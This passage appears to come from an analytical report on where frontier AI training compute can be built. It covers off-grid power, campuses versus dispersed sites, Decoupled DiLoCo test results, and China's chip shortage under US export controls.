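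A developer can avoid these limits by generating its own power, and plans to do so have grown larger since Epoch AI published its analysis in October 2025. At the time, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than one gigawatt of off-grid power. Three months later, Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposals were for campuses with several gigawatts of off-grid power. Grid operators may also push developers to generate their own power. *AI data centers in the US may face power cuts* (Singal, 2026) reports that PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., has proposed cutting power to data centers without their own supply when electricity is scarce. A project with several such data centers on PJM's grid could lose power at all of them at once.

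### Why companies still prefer campuses

A campus avoids the extra permits and network links that distant sites need, and its developer has to find skilled workers and building materials in only one place.

A single campus also leaves a developer free to change its training methods. If a new method required constant communication among all the chips, a developer with ten equal sites could use only a tenth of its capacity for any one run, while a rival with everything on one campus could use all of its capacity. The recent shifts toward reinforcement learning and synthetic data both favor dispersed sites, but a developer has to choose its sites years before it knows which methods it will use on them.

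Epoch AI therefore predicted that companies would build single sites of up to one gigawatt and, for projects above ten gigawatts, would use groups of sites with hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. The one-gigawatt figure was too low. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have both passed one gigawatt of IT power, and the five largest planned campuses will all exceed 1.5 gigawatts.

The second part fits what companies have built so far. Stargate, the project closest to ten gigawatts, consists of seven sites. But OpenAI could give each site a separate job instead of training one model across them.

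Some announced campuses would contradict the prediction if developers finished them. Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026), an unofficial census of US campuses with at least one gigawatt of planned capacity, includes a nine-gigawatt site in Utah and an eight-gigawatt site in West Virginia. Either would outperform a ten-gigawatt dispersed project with a penalty of 1.5, but neither would outperform one with a 5 percent time loss. Crusoe, a data center developer, says its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to ten gigawatts, which would outperform the dispersed project in both cases.

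However, announcements are a poor guide to what will exist by a given date. Only eight of the 55 campuses in Keenable's census were operating or expanding in August 2026, and 38 percent of the announced power had no publicly named AI customer.

### Adding scattered and older chips

A large owner could also use low-communication training to use more chips than any single campus holds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated in late 2025 that 13 large US data centers held about 15 percent of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents delivered worldwide. By September 2026, Epoch AI covered 86 sites, but its *AI data centers* puts their share at only 44 percent. Much of the remaining computing power is probably at smaller sites, which are harder to identify.

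*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also reports how much temporary extra capacity sped up training in Google's test with four permanent learners and others that came and went. All runs used the same total computation, and the extra learners were available for half of it. The baseline was ordinary data parallelism, with a larger batch whenever extra chips were available.

| Extra learners | Training time with Decoupled DiLoCo | Training time with data parallelism |
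|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

With data parallelism, adding a few replicas slowed training. The new replicas first had to copy the model, and every exchange then had to cross slower links with no reserved bandwidth. Decoupled DiLoCo benefited from even one extra learner, and its test scores stayed about the same.

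A simple formula reproduces the Decoupled DiLoCo results:

training time = 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ (1 + extra learners ÷ 4)

Half the work proceeds at normal speed, and the other half speeds up in proportion to the number of learners. Training time therefore could not fall below 0.5 of normal, however many learners joined. With 12 extra learners, the formula gives 0.625, so the reported times include almost no delay for learners joining or leaving. A real run over busy links might have longer delays.

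Google's test of mixed hardware used four learners on each of two types of its own chips. The paper is inconsistent about the types, which are TPU v5e and v5p in the text but v6e and v5p with the results. The researchers adjusted the number of chips per learner to allow for differences in memory. The slowest learners were still 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10 percent variation in speed.

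A grace window for late learners made up for these differences on text tests. It mattered even more on vision tests, where the average score was 37.0 with the window and 25.7 without it. Chips several years apart differ in speed by much more than 18 percent, but a developer can narrow the gap by giving a learner with older chips more of them.

These results suggest that a large owner could use idle or older chips, though every learner must hold the whole model. Many data centers could hold a model with a trillion weights, but most small sites could not hold the 72-trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's design.

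Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI and EPRI, so a three-year-old chip uses around 2.7 times as much electricity per operation as a new one. A developer short of electricity would gain more by replacing old chips than by connecting them. Old chips are most useful where they already have power and would otherwise sit idle. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, similarly expects dispersed computing to supplement the giant clusters rather than replace them.

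### Narrowing the gap or raising everyone's ceiling

The methods are public, so rivals can use them too. This narrows the gap between rivals and the largest project only if the rivals' computing is more scattered than that project's.

The table compares a leader that has ten gigawatts in total, with two at its largest site, and a group of ten smaller companies that each have one 0.3-gigawatt site. It shows how much effective power each side could put into one run, assuming a penalty of 1.5 for low-communication training and a 5 percent time loss for synchronous training over fiber.

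| Who links their sites | Leader | Group | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 GW | 0.3 GW (one company) | 6.7 times |
| Only the group | 2 GW | 2 GW | None |
| Both, with low-communication training | 6.7 GW | 2 GW | 3.3 times |
| Both, but the leader uses fiber | 9.5 GW | 2 GW | 4.8 times |

The group can catch up only if the leader does nothing. If both link their sites, the leader's advantage grows from 1.7 gigawatts to at least 4.7, though it shrinks as a ratio. A company that can't find partners falls further behind, with 0.3 gigawatts compared with the leader's 6.7 or more.

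The largest single sites are close enough in size that two of them training together could exceed a larger one. By Epoch AI's figures, the planned New Carlisle and Stargate New Mexico campuses will together have 3,675 megawatts of IT power. Even if splitting the run divided their effective power by 1.5, they would have the equivalent of 2,450 megawatts, more than Fairwater. But the campuses serve competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Microsoft could also respond by adding its Atlanta campus, which already has a dedicated link to Fairwater.

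Smaller companies that trained a model together would have fewer replicas to merge than volunteer networks do, because each could contribute a whole cluster. Agreeing to give up their own training runs for one shared model would be harder than merging the replicas. Every partner would also normally hold a full copy of the weights, so any of them could leave with the model.

Allied governments could combine national clusters in the same way, so they would not have to choose one country to host all the equipment. They would still need chips, most of which come from American companies. A US rule of November 2026 requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. American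 companies could therefore expand more easily in those five countries than a local alliance trying to catch up with them.

### Chinese developers

China already has computing spread over many places. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers in 2023, although most were not built for AI training. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by the data center services company Introl, describes a network that has connected computing in 40 cities since December 2025. Introl repeats a claim that the network is 98 percent as efficient as a single data center. That would be slightly better than Nvidia's result between Chicago and Virginia, but the claim is weak evidence about a frontier training run.

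The chips are a bigger problem than the connections. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, which Epoch AI puts at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The Huawei site draws 170 megawatts, or 18 percent of the power that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 at the time, so it uses about 2.6 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computation.

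If linking sites carried no penalty, 14 sites like Horinger would match Colossus 2. Epoch AI's rule for the replica penalty raises the number to about 27, which would need chips equivalent to 2.2 million H100s. For comparison, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that importing three million H200s, which do arithmetic at about the same speed as H100s, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

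Huawei can't easily make up the difference. Its output depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Dispersal helps when a single site can't get enough electricity, but it doesn't fix China's main shortage, which is of chips.

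Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says the November rule should stop companies from using this remote access to get around limits on chip shipments. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center gives companies headquartered in China, or certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each.

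According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work over a network. A cloud company therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among its own sites.

The outcome is less clear if a developer rents 750 H100s from each of 21 unrelated companies and joins them over the internet. The developer's own software would link the sites, and a supplier that didn't know about the arrangement might not need a license. The sites would together have nearly as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but by Epoch AI's rule the run would need 1.8 times as much computation. Even without that penalty, matching Colossus 2 would take more than 1,500 such rentals, and that many would be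 very hard to hide.

Chinese developers' expectations suggest they can't easily replace large overseas clusters. The Chinese AI company Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).
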